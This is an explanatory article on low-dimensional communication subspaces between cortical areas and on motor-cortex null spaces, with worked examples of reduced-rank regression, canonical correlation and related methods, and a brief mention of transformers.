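# Low-dimensional communication subspaces between cortical areas, and their counterparts in transformers

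## Population activity as a point in a space, and what a linear readout can see

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of many areas that differ in their wiring and in what their neurons respond to. Most of what an animal does, from seeing to moving, depends on signals between these areas. For a long time neuroscientists studied these signals through pairs of neurons or summary voltages that pool many cells. Larger electrode arrays then let them record dozens of neurons in each of two areas at once, and ask which patterns of activity in one area correlate with activity in the other. Often only a few patterns do, and researchers call the space of those patterns a communication subspace. The term comes from linear algebra, as do most of the methods and disputes around it, but examples with two or three neurons are enough to introduce the ideas.

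### What the electrodes record

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and look much alike, so the information lies in when and how often they occur. An electrode in the tissue picks up voltage changes from the cells around it. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the usual processing, in which software filters out the slow part of the voltage, marks each excursion past a threshold as a candidate spike, and groups the candidates by waveform shape into putative single neurons. The grouping is imperfect. The recordings used in *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) include some small clusters of cells alongside well-isolated ones, and the analysis treats each cluster as one neuron. The analyst then counts each neuron's spikes in short time bins. Semedo used bins of 100 milliseconds.

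Those recordings come from V1 and V2, the two largest areas of the macaque monkey's visual cortex. V1, the primary visual cortex, is where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. V2 lies next to V1 and receives much of its output. The two areas are densely connected, with feedforward connections from V1 to V2 and feedback connections from V2 to V1.

Some V1 neurons that project to V2 also receive direct input from V2. Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021), in *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, injected three macaques with viruses that label cells that synapse directly onto V1 neurons projecting to V2. They found labelled cells in V2, but not in the other visual areas that send feedback to V1.

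An analysis uses the activity of one group of neurons, the source population, to try to predict the activity of another, the target population. The analyst assigns these labels for the calculation, and they do not describe the anatomy. Wu and Pillow (2025) note in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* that no region is purely input or purely output, and that swapping the labels gives the analysis in the other direction.

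### Activity space

A population's activity in one time bin can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each recorded neuron, where each neuron's spike count is its coordinate. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) call this an activity space in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns*, and they give each brain area its own. If three neurons fire 2, 1 and 5 spikes, the population is at (2, 1, 5). The arithmetic is the same for a hundred neurons, although nobody can picture the space. Distance in activity space is unrelated to where the neurons lie in the brain.

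A recording produces a cloud of points in this space. Semedo's monkeys viewed drifting gratings (patterns of moving stripes) at eight orientations. Each grating appeared 400 times, and each presentation gave ten bins, which makes 4,000 points per grating. The points scatter even though the image was the same each time. The average response to a grating is the mean over its 400 presentations, and the trial-to-trial fluctuation is the response on one presentation minus that average. If the average of the three neurons is (3, 1, 4) and they fire (2, 1, 5) on some trial, the fluctuation is (−1, 0, 1). The first neuron fired one spike fewer than usual and the third fired one more.

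There are two reasons to work with fluctuations rather than averages. First, two areas that respond to the same picture will have related averages even if neither sends anything to the other, and subtracting the averages removes that relation. Second, there are few averages to work with. Eight gratings give eight average vectors, which can spread over at most seven dimensions around their centre, however many neurons the experimenter records. Semedo checked that the remaining relation was specific to the trial by pairing V1 activity from one presentation with V2 activity from another, keeping the time bins in step. V1 activity could then no longer predict V2 activity. Subtracting the averages does not remove every confound, however. A change in the animal's alertness, for instance, could change activity in both areas together on a given trial.

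### Variance, principal components and dimension

A direction in activity space is a pattern of firing changes across neurons. Moving along (1, 1, 0) raises the firing of the first two neurons equally and leaves the third unchanged, while moving along (1, −1, 0) raises the first and lowers the second. Projecting each fluctuation onto a direction, scaled to length one so that directions are comparable, gives one number per time bin. The variance of those numbers measures how much the population fluctuates in that pattern.

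Two neurons that tend to rise and fall together might have counts with a variance of 4 each and a covariance of 3. The variance along the direction (1, 1) is then (4 + 4 + 2 × 3)/2 = 7, and along (1, −1) it is (4 + 4 − 2 × 3)/2 = 1. The total is 8, the same as the sum of the two neurons' separate variances, but seven eighths of it lies along one direction. For any number of neurons, principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. These principal components are the eigenvectors of the neurons' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

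The dimension of a space is the number of independent directions in it, meaning that no direction is a weighted sum of the others. A subspace is a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line (one dimension) or a plane (two). Real data never lie exactly in a small subspace, so we need a convention for counting their dimensions. A common convention is to count the principal components needed to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 80%. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) sets out this convention formally.

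Population activity often fills fewer dimensions than there are neurons because neurons do not vary independently. They share inputs and excite and inhibit one another. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* gives the example of the primary motor cortex, where tens of millions of neurons control at most several hundred muscles, so a good deal of their activity has to covary.

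The estimated number of dimensions depends a lot on the method, as an example with weak correlations shows. In Semedo's recordings, the average correlation between the fluctuations of two V1 neurons was only 0.07. Suppose that 100 neurons each have a variance of 1 and that every pair has exactly this correlation. The variance is then 1 + 99 × 0.07, or about 7.9, along the pattern in which all the neurons rise together, and 0.93 along every perpendicular direction. The shared pattern therefore has more than eight times the variance of any perpendicular one, even though the correlation is barely visible in any one pair. Yet that pattern holds only 8% of the total variance, and reaching 80% would take 79 principal components.

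Factor analysis gives a different count of dimensions for the same population. It splits each neuron's variance into a part shared with other neurons and a part of its own, and counts dimensions only in the shared part. For the 100 neurons above, it would return one dimension. Semedo applied it to size-matched V1 and V2 populations, averaging about 22 neurons, and found 3.7 shared dimensions in V1 and 5.0 in V2. Those counts are small for 22 neurons, but they leave out much of each neuron's individual activity.

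Both methods fit flat shapes, so they can need many dimensions to describe activity that follows a curve. If each neuron fires most for one preferred angle and less for angles further away, the population's activity traces a closed loop as the angle changes. One number, the angle, specifies the position on the loop, but the loop bends through many dimensions, and through more of them when the tuning is narrower. De and Chaudhuri proved that for bell-shaped tuning to several features, the number of principal components needed to explain a fixed share of variance grows exponentially with the number of features. It can reach many thousands even with few features. A count of linear dimensions therefore does not measure how many variables a population encodes. For this reason, Bayones and colleagues use "subspace" for what a linear method finds, and reserve "manifold" for a shape, possibly curved,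 that recurs across sessions and demonstrably constrains the activity. Fluctuations around a single average response cover a smaller region, where a flat approximation is more likely to hold.

### Linear readouts, rank and null space

Now suppose that each neuron in a second, downstream population responds to a weighted sum of the upstream neurons' activity. Byron Yu of Carnegie Mellon University, one of Semedo's supervisors, describes the relation in these terms in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*. This weighted sum is called a linear readout. It is an approximation, because real neurons have thresholds and limits to their firing rate. Semedo treats it as a local approximation, a straight-line fit to a relation that may be curved over a wider range.

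Suppose the downstream neuron weights three upstream neurons by (1, 1, 0). If their activity is (2, 1, 5), its output is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 3. The table shows how the output responds to changes in their activity.

| Change in upstream activity | New activity | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1, 5) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (3, 0, 5) | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 6) | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 5) | 4 |
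| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 5) | 5 |

Changes along (1, −1, 0) do not affect the output because the gain from the first neuron cancels the loss from the second. Changes along (0, 0, 1) have no effect because the third neuron has zero weight. Any combination of the two also has no effect, so together they span a plane of changes that the readout maps to zero, called its null space. The one direction perpendicular to this plane is (1, 1, 0), the weight vector itself. The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions it passes on. Here the rank is 1 and the null space has 2 dimensions, which add up to the number of inputs, as they do for any linear map.

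A null space consists of activity patterns and need not correspond to any set of neurons. In the example, the first two neurons both have full weight, but they can fluctuate by any amount without changing the output, as long as their changes are equal and opposite. When the first neuron changes alone, as in the fourth row, its change splits into (½, ½, 0) and (½, −½, 0), and only the first part affects the output.

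The size of a fluctuation also doesn't determine whether it affects the readout. If the third neuron is by far the most variable of the three and varies independently of the others, the first principal component points along (0, 0, 1), and the strongest pattern in the population lies entirely in the null space. Principal components depend on the activity and the null space depends on the weights, so the two need not align.

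With several downstream neurons, the weights form a matrix with one set of weights per neuron. Adding a second neuron with weights (0, 0, 1) gives the third upstream neuron an effect, raises the rank to 2, and shrinks the null space to the line through (1, −1, 0). A third downstream neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) leaves the rank and null space unchanged, because its output is the sum of the other two. If its weights were (1, 0, 0) instead, the rank would be 3 and every upstream change would affect the output. The rank is the number of linearly independent sets of weights. It can be far below the number of downstream neurons, but it can't exceed the number of either downstream or upstream neurons.

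The sessions that Semedo analysed had on average about 113 neurons in V1 and 29 in V2. A linear map from 113 inputs to 29 outputs has a rank of at most 29 and a null space of at least 84 dimensions, whatever the brain is doing. The existence of V1 patterns that do not affect the recorded V2 neurons therefore follows from the neuron counts alone. The result is informative only if the rank is well below 29 and also below what the correlations within each population would produce on their own.

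The experimenter sees only the activity on both sides, not the weights, and has to infer the map from which activity predicts which. In the example with one downstream neuron, suppose that a common input makes the third upstream neuron rise and fall with the first. The third neuron's spike count will then predict the output, although its weight is zero and changing its activity alone would not affect the output. Recordings by themselves therefore show which directions predict the target's activity, and these may differ from the directions the target reads.

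The components of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, also exchange vectors through linear maps, so we can ask which directions each map passes on and which it sends to zero.

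## Private dimensions, from motor cortex to the communication subspace

Researchers first worked out the idea that a population of neurons can be active without affecting its targets by studying movement, where the output is easy to measure. In an instructed-delay task, a monkey sees the target of a reach but must keep its arm still until a go signal. During the delay, neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) change their firing in ways that depend on the direction of the coming reach. Both areas project to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles, yet the muscles stay quiet during the delay.

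One long-standing explanation is that delay activity is a weaker version of movement activity, below the threshold needed to activate the muscles. Another is that a class of inhibitory neurons acts as a gate, blocking the output until the go signal. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* reports no clear sign of such neurons in its recordings, though it notes that they might be rare or hard to record. It also raises the possibility that no gate is needed, because many different patterns of PMd activity should evoke the same M1 activity, and preparatory activity could be limited to those patterns.

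Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cortical neurons' firing rates, and each neuron fires 10 spikes per second at rest. Before a leftward reach they fire at 14 and 6, and before a rightward reach at 6 and 14. The sum is 20 in all three cases, so the muscle receives the same input even though the cortical activity differs between the two plans. Its input changes only when the sum does, for example when the rates go from 14 and 6 to 18 and 10.

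### Preparing a reach without moving

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *Cortical activity in the null space*. Lebedev (2017) describes their method in a commentary with the same title. The experimenters recorded from M1 and PMd and measured the electrical activity of the arm muscles while monkeys made straight and curved reaches from a central position. They reduced the neural activity to a few principal components and fitted a linear readout from those components to the muscle activity, using only data from the movement period. They called the directions that this readout passes on "output-potent" and those it maps to zero "output-null".

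They then applied the same weights to the delay period, and the predicted muscle activity was close to zero. They also projected the delay activity onto the output-null and output-potent directions and found that most of the variance was in the output-null directions. They repeated the analysis with PMd as the source and M1 in place of the muscles, to test whether PMd could prepare without driving M1.

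This is a test only because the weights are fitted on one period and applied to another. Muscle activity hardly varies during the delay, so weights fitted to the delay would have predicted almost no output whatever the cortex was doing. The variance comparison also needs a baseline. If six components feed three outputs, half of the dimensions are output-null, and activity in random directions would on average have half of its variance in them. Only a share well above that baseline suggests that preparatory activity avoids the output-potent directions.

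Lebedev's main objection is that Kaufman's finding conflicts with an older result. Georgopoulos and colleagues had assigned each M1 neuron a preferred direction of movement, weighted these directions by the neurons' firing, and added them up. The sum, called the population vector, is also a linear readout. In a very similar delay task, it pointed towards the movement before the movement began, so some of the delay activity was output-potent for that readout. Both findings can be true because the population vector reads out a direction in space while Kaufman's weights read out muscle activity, and readouts with different weights have different null spaces.

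The two tasks also differed in where the monkeys looked. Kaufman's monkeys had to fixate the centre during the delay and could look away once they reached, while Georgopoulos's monkeys could look at the target throughout. Gaze direction affects firing in both M1 and PMd, so a change of gaze between delay and movement could make the activity patterns differ for reasons unrelated to holding the arm still. Lebedev allows that Georgopoulos could equally be the one in error, because his population vector may have followed gaze. Making the monkeys fixate during the reach as well would help separate these possibilities.

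Lebedev also doubts that the fitted weights correspond to real connections, since a common input to cortical neurons and muscles could produce the same correlations. Decoders for brain-machine interfaces, which are fitted in a similar way, typically fail when the task changes greatly, such as from forward to backward walking. The regression's near-zero output during the delay might likewise be a failure to generalize beyond the conditions it was fitted to.

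### Later work on preparation

If output-null activity prepares a movement, it should appear even when the task has no delay. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compares cued, self-initiated, and quasi-automatic reaches. In all three, activity in a preparatory subspace came before activity in a movement subspace, though by only a few tens of milliseconds in the quasi-automatic reaches. Before self-initiated reaches, preparatory activity grew until just before the arm moved, which would be odd if it served to suppress the movement. The preparatory state for each reach direction was also similar across the three contexts.

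In *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching*, one preparatory dimension in PMd captured about 80% of the variance related to reach direction, and activity along it shrank as the target became less certain. Both studies support the view that preparation and movement use different patterns. They are weaker evidence that preparatory patterns cannot reach the muscles, because this kind of analysis defines subspaces from cortical activity during preparation and movement, without fitting a readout to the muscles.

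A circuit also needs a way to keep its activity in the null space. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The model requires activity to be in the null space by the end of preparation. Without a penalty on early movement, activity briefly leaves the null space at the start of preparation, and the simulated hand drifts unless something else gates the output. With the penalty, feedback through the loop can hold activity in the null space, which a simple feedforward strategy cannot do. The null space and the gate are therefore compatible, and a real circuit might use both.

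Eye movements are a counterexample. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) recorded from the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that controls smooth pursuit, the movement by which the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement, which they take as evidence against the null-space account. They propose that the area's output sets a gain. If the command to the eyes is the gain multiplied by the target's motion, doubling the gain has no effect while the target is still but doubles the response once it moves. Preparation can then proceed without movement even though the downstream circuit receives all of the preparatory activity. A linear readout cannot represent this multiplication because it only adds its inputs.

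Some activity before a movement may be a response to sensory input rather than preparation. Muscles begin to contract before a limb visibly moves, and *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex* suggests that sensory signals from these early contractions drive part of this M1 activity in mice. The paper presents this as an addition to the null-space account, which could still explain the rest.

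The clearest case of cancellation comes from outside the cerebral cortex. Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025), in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, studied Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in marmosets. By averaging the eye movements that accompanied each cell's spikes, they found the direction in which those spikes displaced the eyes. When two cells fired, their displacements added as vectors. Across the population, the components perpendicular to the intended movement cancelled. For instance, cells with displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) would together produce (2, 0), a purely horizontal movement. The analysis measures each cell's effect separately and does not depend on weights fitted to the whole population.

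### From muscles to another cortical area

The same algebra applies when the output is the activity of other neurons. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, for example, splits the activity of many brain regions into movement and movement-null dimensions by comparing it with activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking. The communication subspace extends the idea to two cortical populations and their trial-to-trial fluctuations.

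Let x be a fluctuation of the source population, with one entry per neuron, and let ŷ = Wx be the best linear prediction of the target's fluctuation. Each row of W holds the weights for one target neuron and is a direction in the source's activity space. The rows span a subspace perpendicular to the null space of W, and only the part of x in that subspace affects ŷ.

A predictive dimension is a direction in the spanned subspace. A private dimension is a direction n along which the source fluctuates but for which Wn = 0. The spanned subspace is a communication subspace if it has fewer dimensions than the source's fluctuations and fewer than the target's.

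Definitions in the literature are looser. Semedo calls a dimension private if it does not lie in the predictive subspace. Taken literally, this includes directions at an oblique angle to the subspace, which are partly predictive. Wu and Pillow require private patterns to be perpendicular to the subspace, but call communication low-rank whenever the rank is below the number of neurons in either area. Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, use the same mathematics but prefer the name "additive interaction subspace", because a regression on simultaneous activity does not establish that one area transmits to the other.

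Semedo compares the V1 and V2 results directly with Kaufman's. Kaufman's analysis used responses averaged over trials, whereas Semedo's uses single-trial fluctuations in populations that were chosen from connected layers and have overlapping receptive fields (the parts of the visual scene to which neurons respond). Studying two cortical areas was not entirely new, since Kaufman had already related PMd to M1.

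The claims also differ. An output-null space must exist when neurons far outnumber muscles, and Kaufman found that preparatory activity stays within it. Between two large cortical areas, private dimensions may not exist at all. The evidence for a communication subspace is that the fitted map has low rank even though the source is active in many other directions during the same period.

### A map of rank 2

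Wu and Pillow illustrate the definition with three source neurons and four target neurons. Suppose the target neurons weight the source neurons by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The first two each copy one source neuron, the third adds those two source neurons, and the fourth takes their difference.

| Source fluctuation | Predicted target fluctuation |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
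| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, −1, 3) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |
| (2, −1, −3) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

The third and fourth sets of weights are combinations of the first two, so the rank is 2. Every predictive dimension lies in the plane of the first two source neurons, and (0, 0, 1) is private as long as the third neuron fluctuates. The last two rows of the table differ only along that direction, so the target's predicted response is the same for both.

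The direction (1, 0, 1) is neither predictive nor private, because it combines the predictive (1, 0, 0) with the private (0, 0, 1). Most directions in an activity space are mixtures like this.

We can also carry out the map in two steps, first reducing the three source numbers to two and then expanding those two into four target numbers. The source can therefore affect the four target neurons only within a plane of their activity space, spanned by (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The pattern (−1, −1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to this plane, so any target fluctuation along it must have a cause other than the source. The target therefore has private dimensions too.

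### Hard cases

**A weakly read direction.** If the first target neuron's weights are changed to (1, 0, 0.05), the rank is 3 and the source has no private dimension, but a recording could easily miss the change. Suppose the source neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, and the first explains 15% of the target neuron's variance, about what the V1 population explained in V2. After the first source neuron's contribution is removed, the correlation between the third source neuron and the target neuron is about 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.016 in 4,000 independent time bins. With 100 trials instead of 400, Semedo's analysis found only one predictive dimension on average. In practice, a dimension is called "private" when the data show no reliable effect of it on the target.

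A source neuron's influence on the target neuron also depends on the size of its fluctuations, not only on its weight. If the third neuron's fluctuations were twenty times larger, a weight of 0.05 would give it as much influence as the first source neuron has. Calling a direction private because its weight is small could then miss a major input.

The definition of a private dimension requires the source to fluctuate along it. Suppose the third source neuron fires exactly five spikes in every bin. Its fluctuation is always zero, so a weight of 0 and a weight of 100 fit the recording equally well. We cannot tell from the data whether the target reads this direction, and there is no activity along it to keep private. Semedo applied a similar check, testing whether V1 activity outside the communication subspace could still predict other V1 neurons.

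The opposite case is a direction that would affect the target if source activity varied along it. Output-potent directions in motor cortex nearly fit this description during movement preparation. A regression fitted only to delay-period activity could miss them, because it can detect a direction only if activity varies along it.

There may be few predictive dimensions simply because the target activity is itself low-dimensional. If every target neuron responded identically, one dimension would be enough to predict them all, however many dimensions the source activity had. The other source directions would still be private, but we could not conclude that the connection between the areas was selective. Semedo therefore compares the number of predictive dimensions with the number of dimensions of shared fluctuation in the target.

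This comparison is conservative. If the four target neurons in the example receive no other input and have no noise, their activity fills exactly two dimensions because the map has rank 2. The test would then find no difference, even though the wiring discards the third source direction. The target can have more shared dimensions than the source predicts only if some of its shared fluctuations come from elsewhere, such as other areas, its own internal connections, or source neurons outside the recording.

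A dimension of source activity can be private with respect to one target area and predictive for another. If target A reads the first and second of three source neurons, and target B reads the first and third, then (0, 0, 1) is private with respect to A and predictive for B, (0, 1, 0) is the reverse, and activity along (1, 0, 0) reaches both. Semedo simulated a source with two downstream areas that read planes at different angles, and activity perpendicular to one area's plane still drove the other area. When both areas read all three dimensions, every fluctuation reached both.

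A private dimension is therefore private only with respect to a particular target. In these recordings, the target is the sample of neurons near the electrodes, and other neurons in the same area may read directions that the sample does not. A source with several targets can also have fewer dimensions that are private with respect to all of them. If the source fluctuates in ten dimensions and three targets each read two, as few as four dimensions may be private with respect to all three.

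Suppose the third source neuron averages two spikes for one image and eight for another, while the other two neurons respond equally to both. An experimenter could identify the image from the third neuron with high accuracy, but the target could not, because its weights on that neuron are zero. Decoding a stimulus from an area shows that the information is present there, but not whether any other area uses it.

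Information along a private dimension may still reach the target later. If connections within the source turn a fluctuation along (0, 0, 1) into one along (1, 0, 0) in the next time bin, the target will respond one bin late. The original direction would appear private in a regression on simultaneous activity, but predictive in one that allowed for the delay. Motor preparation may work this way. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024) describes output-null activity as essential to the computation that produces a movement, even though it does not drive the muscles directly.

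## How reduced-rank regression estimates a communication subspace

The examples so far started from known weights. To estimate the weights from recorded spike counts, most studies use reduced-rank regression, a linear regression from many inputs to many outputs in which the analyst caps the rank of the weight matrix. Fitting the same data at rank 1, rank 2 and so on shows how many dimensions the prediction needs. The cap also reduces the number of free parameters. Celotto and colleagues point out that this matters because brain recordings usually have too few samples. A full map from 111 source neurons to 37 target neurons has 4,107 weights, while a rank-4 map between the same neurons has 576 free parameters.

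### Preparing the data

The analyst first arranges the counts in two tables, X and Y, whose rows represent the same time bins. X has one column per source neuron, and Y has one column per target neuron.

Wide bins give more reliable counts but obscure fast changes. Wu and Pillow recommend bins as wide as possible without exceeding the timescale on which the signals fluctuate. Wider bins also yield fewer rows of data, since a one-second response gives ten rows at 100 milliseconds but only one at one second. Semedo tried widths from 20 milliseconds to one second and warns against attributing the weaker results at the widest bins to timescale, because those fits had fewer rows. If signals take time to travel between the areas, the analyst can pair each source bin with a slightly later target bin, try several lags, and keep the lag that predicts best.

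The next step is centring. Semedo subtracted each neuron's average response separately for every time bin after stimulus onset. Leaving the averages in usually adds one dimension, because the source's mean response then helps to predict the target's. Wu and Pillow think subtraction is appropriate if the stimulus reaches the target without passing through the source. That is doubtful for V1 and V2, since V2 receives much of V1's output, and subtraction there also removes some genuine communication.

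Semedo also fitted each grating separately, which allows the map to differ between stimuli. A low rank in these fits therefore applies to only one grating at a time. If each of eight gratings used its own two dimensions, every fit would have rank 2, but the eight together could involve as many as 16 dimensions.

### From least squares to a low-rank map

With X and Y centred, the calculation has four steps.

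1. Fit ordinary least squares: B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. This matrix has one column of weights per target neuron, so it is the transpose of the W used earlier.
2. Compute the predicted target activity, Ŷ = XB.
3. Find the principal components of Ŷ, which are the eigenvectors of ŶᵀŶ, and put the top r of them in the columns of a matrix Vᵣ.
4. Project the weights onto those components: Bᵣ = BVᵣVᵣᵀ.

Step 3 uses the principal components of the predicted target activity. These generally differ from the principal components of the source activity and of the target's actual activity, much of which the source doesn't predict.

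To see why these steps give the best map of rank r, take any candidate weight matrix C of that rank. Writing ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a table, its prediction error splits into two parts:

‖Y − XC‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XC‖²

There is no cross term because the least-squares errors, Y − Ŷ, are uncorrelated with every source neuron and therefore with any weighted sum of source neurons. The first part is the same for every C, so we minimize the total by bringing XC as close as possible to Ŷ. The closest table of rank r is the projection of Ŷ onto its top r principal components. That projection equals XBVᵣVᵣᵀ, so the weights in step 4 produce it.

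The columns of BVᵣ span the estimated communication subspace. They need not be perpendicular to one another, but the source's fluctuations along them are uncorrelated. Individual columns deserve little interpretation, because the data determine the subspace but the choice of axes within it is a convention. The same map can be factored in many ways. For example, doubling BVᵣ and halving Vᵣ, or mixing the columns of one and undoing the mixture in the other, leaves every prediction unchanged.

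### Why a weaker weight can win

Reduced-rank regression gives a different answer from using the singular value decomposition to find the rank-r matrix closest to the least-squares weights. Wu and Pillow show why with a small example. Suppose the first target neuron receives input from the first source neuron with a weight of 2, and the second target neuron receives input from the second source neuron with a weight of 1. The source neurons fluctuate independently, with variances of 1 and 9, respectively.

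A source neuron contributes variance to its target equal to its own variance times the square of the weight. The first connection, with source variance 1 and weight 2, contributes 1 × 2² = 4. The second, with source variance 9 and weight 1, contributes 9 × 1² = 9, for a total of 13. With the rank capped at 1, reduced-rank regression keeps the second connection and explains 9 of the 13. Truncating the weight matrix keeps the first connection, because its weight is larger, and explains only 4. The two procedures give the same result when the source has equal variance in every direction.

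Truncation also depends on the units. If the analyst divides each source neuron's counts by their standard deviation, both source variances become 1 and the weights become 2 and 3, so truncation keeps the second connection. Reduced-rank regression gives the same predictions either way because it works on Ŷ, which stays the same when the source neurons are rescaled. Rescaling the target neurons does change the result, because the method maximizes the variance it explains in the target.

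### Describing the fitted map

Wu and Pillow propose several measures for describing a map once it has been fitted. The input alignment index measures how far the communicated patterns coincide with the dominant dimensions of the source. Let a be the variance that the map delivers to the target, which is 13 in the example. If we could rotate the map so that its largest weight acted on the source's largest fluctuation, it would deliver 2² × 9 + 1² × 1 = 37. The opposite pairing would deliver 2² × 1 + 1² × 9 = 13. The index places a between these extremes:

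(a − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) = (13 − 13) / (37 − 13) = 0

The alignment is as poor as it can be, because the larger weight acts on the smaller fluctuation.

But this value depends on the rank. If we cap the rank at 1, only the second connection remains, with a weight of 1 acting on a variance of 9. A single weight of 1 could deliver a variance of at most 9 and at least 1, so the index is (9 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 1. The same data therefore show no alignment at rank 2 and perfect alignment at rank 1. In general, reduced-rank regression favours directions in which the source varies a lot, so a strict cap tends to keep the well-aligned part of the map. This makes alignment values from fits of different rank hard to compare.

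The participation ratio measures how evenly the predicted variance is spread over dimensions. It is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is (4 + 9)²/(4² + 9²) = 169/97, or about 1.7. Two equal variances would give exactly 2. The ratio is useful when a fit has many weak dimensions. Wu and Pillow describe a rank-10 map with 95% of its predicted variance in two dimensions. If those two share it equally and the other eight share the rest, the participation ratio is about 2.2.

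Neither measure shows how much of the target's activity the source explains. To measure this, Wu and Pillow divide the communicated variance by the target's total variance and call the result the communication fraction. If the two target neurons in the example also each have independent noise with variance 36, their total variances are 40 and 45, and the fraction is 13/85, or about 15%.

This fraction tends to be too high when the analyst computes it on the data used for fitting, because least squares will find some relation even between unrelated populations. With 111 source neurons and 4,000 independent time bins, a fit between unrelated populations would explain about 111/4,000, or 3%, of the target's variance. With 1,000 bins it would explain about 11%.

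The output alignment index measures whether the communicated variance lies along the target's larger or smaller fluctuations. Wu and Pillow multiply the communicated variance along each target principal component by the total variance along it, and add up the products. They can't use the same hypothetical rotation here, because changing what the target receives would change the target's activity. In the example, the sum is 9 × 45 + 4 × 40 = 565. It would be 585 if all 13 units of variance had been along the larger component, and 520 if they had been along the smaller one. The index is (565 − 520)/(585 − 520), or about 0.7. The rank-2 map is as badly aligned as possible with the source and fairly well aligned with the target.

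### Principal component regression and canonical correlation

Two other common methods also look for a few dimensions that relate two populations, but they maximize different quantities. Principal component regression first finds the directions in which the source varies most, without using the target, and then predicts the target from those directions. It works well if the source's dominant dimensions are also the predictive ones, but fails if the communication subspace avoids them.

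Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of source neurons and the weighted sum of target neurons that are most correlated with each other. *Identification of interacting neural populations* describes the next steps, in which the analyst removes the variation along this first pair, finds the most correlated pair in what is left, and repeats. Because a correlation has no units, the first pair can account for hardly any of the target's variance.

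The differences show up if we extend the example to four independent source neurons, each connected to its own target neuron.

| Connection | Source variance | Weight | Variance explained | Target noise | Share of target neuron explained | Method that ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 10% | Truncating the weights |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 20% | Reduced-rank regression |
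| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 36 | 10% | Principal component regression |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | Canonical correlation analysis |

If limited to one dimension, each of the four methods would return a different connection from the same data. None of them is wrong, because they use different criteria (the largest weight, the most predicted variance, the largest source fluctuation and the strongest correlation). The literature doesn't always distinguish the methods by name. For example, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, group both reduced-rank regression and canonical correlation analysis under "communication subspace analysis", while noting that the first prioritizes predictive accuracy and the second correlation.

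Semedo describes canonical correlation analysis as a symmetric version of reduced-rank regression. Both methods adjust for the size of the source's fluctuations, but only canonical correlation analysis also does this for the target. If the target's fluctuations have equal variance in all directions, the two methods find the same source dimensions. With a single target neuron, both reduce to ordinary linear regression.

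Canonical correlation analysis can overfit, because with enough neurons some weighted sums will correlate by chance. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* applied the method to simulated brain areas, after first reducing the activity to its ten largest principal components. It found the canonical dimensions on half of the trials, measured the correlations on the other half, and repeated this 250 times. It recovered two dimensions, as expected for its model. But reducing the activity to its largest components first has the same weakness as principal component regression. An analyst who kept only the top two source components in the table would discard connection 4 before looking for correlations.

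### Unequal noise

Ordinary reduced-rank regression gives errors of the same size equal weight in every target neuron. This is the best choice when all target neurons have equal and independent noise, but real neurons rarely do. Wu and Pillow's full-covariance version weights the errors by the inverse of the noise covariance, so errors in noisy directions count for less. It would rank the connections in the table by explained variance divided by noise. Connection 4 scores 1/1 and connection 2 scores 9/36, so connection 4 now comes first, as it does for canonical correlation.

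The noise covariance isn't known beforehand. Wu and Pillow start by assuming equal noise, fit the weights, estimate the noise from the prediction errors, and refit, repeating until the estimates converge, which typically takes one to ten rounds. In simulations with 50 neurons on each side and a true rank of 2, their method's advantage over ordinary reduced-rank regression grew as they increased the noise along one direction. In a V1-V2 recording from Semedo's study, with 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons, the advantage was modest and appeared only at ranks above 3. They suspect that the recording had too few samples to estimate the noise well.

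### Ridge penalties

Scarce data cause a second problem, which is that least squares can assign large weights on weak evidence. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the prediction error. The least-squares weights in step 1 then become

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero.

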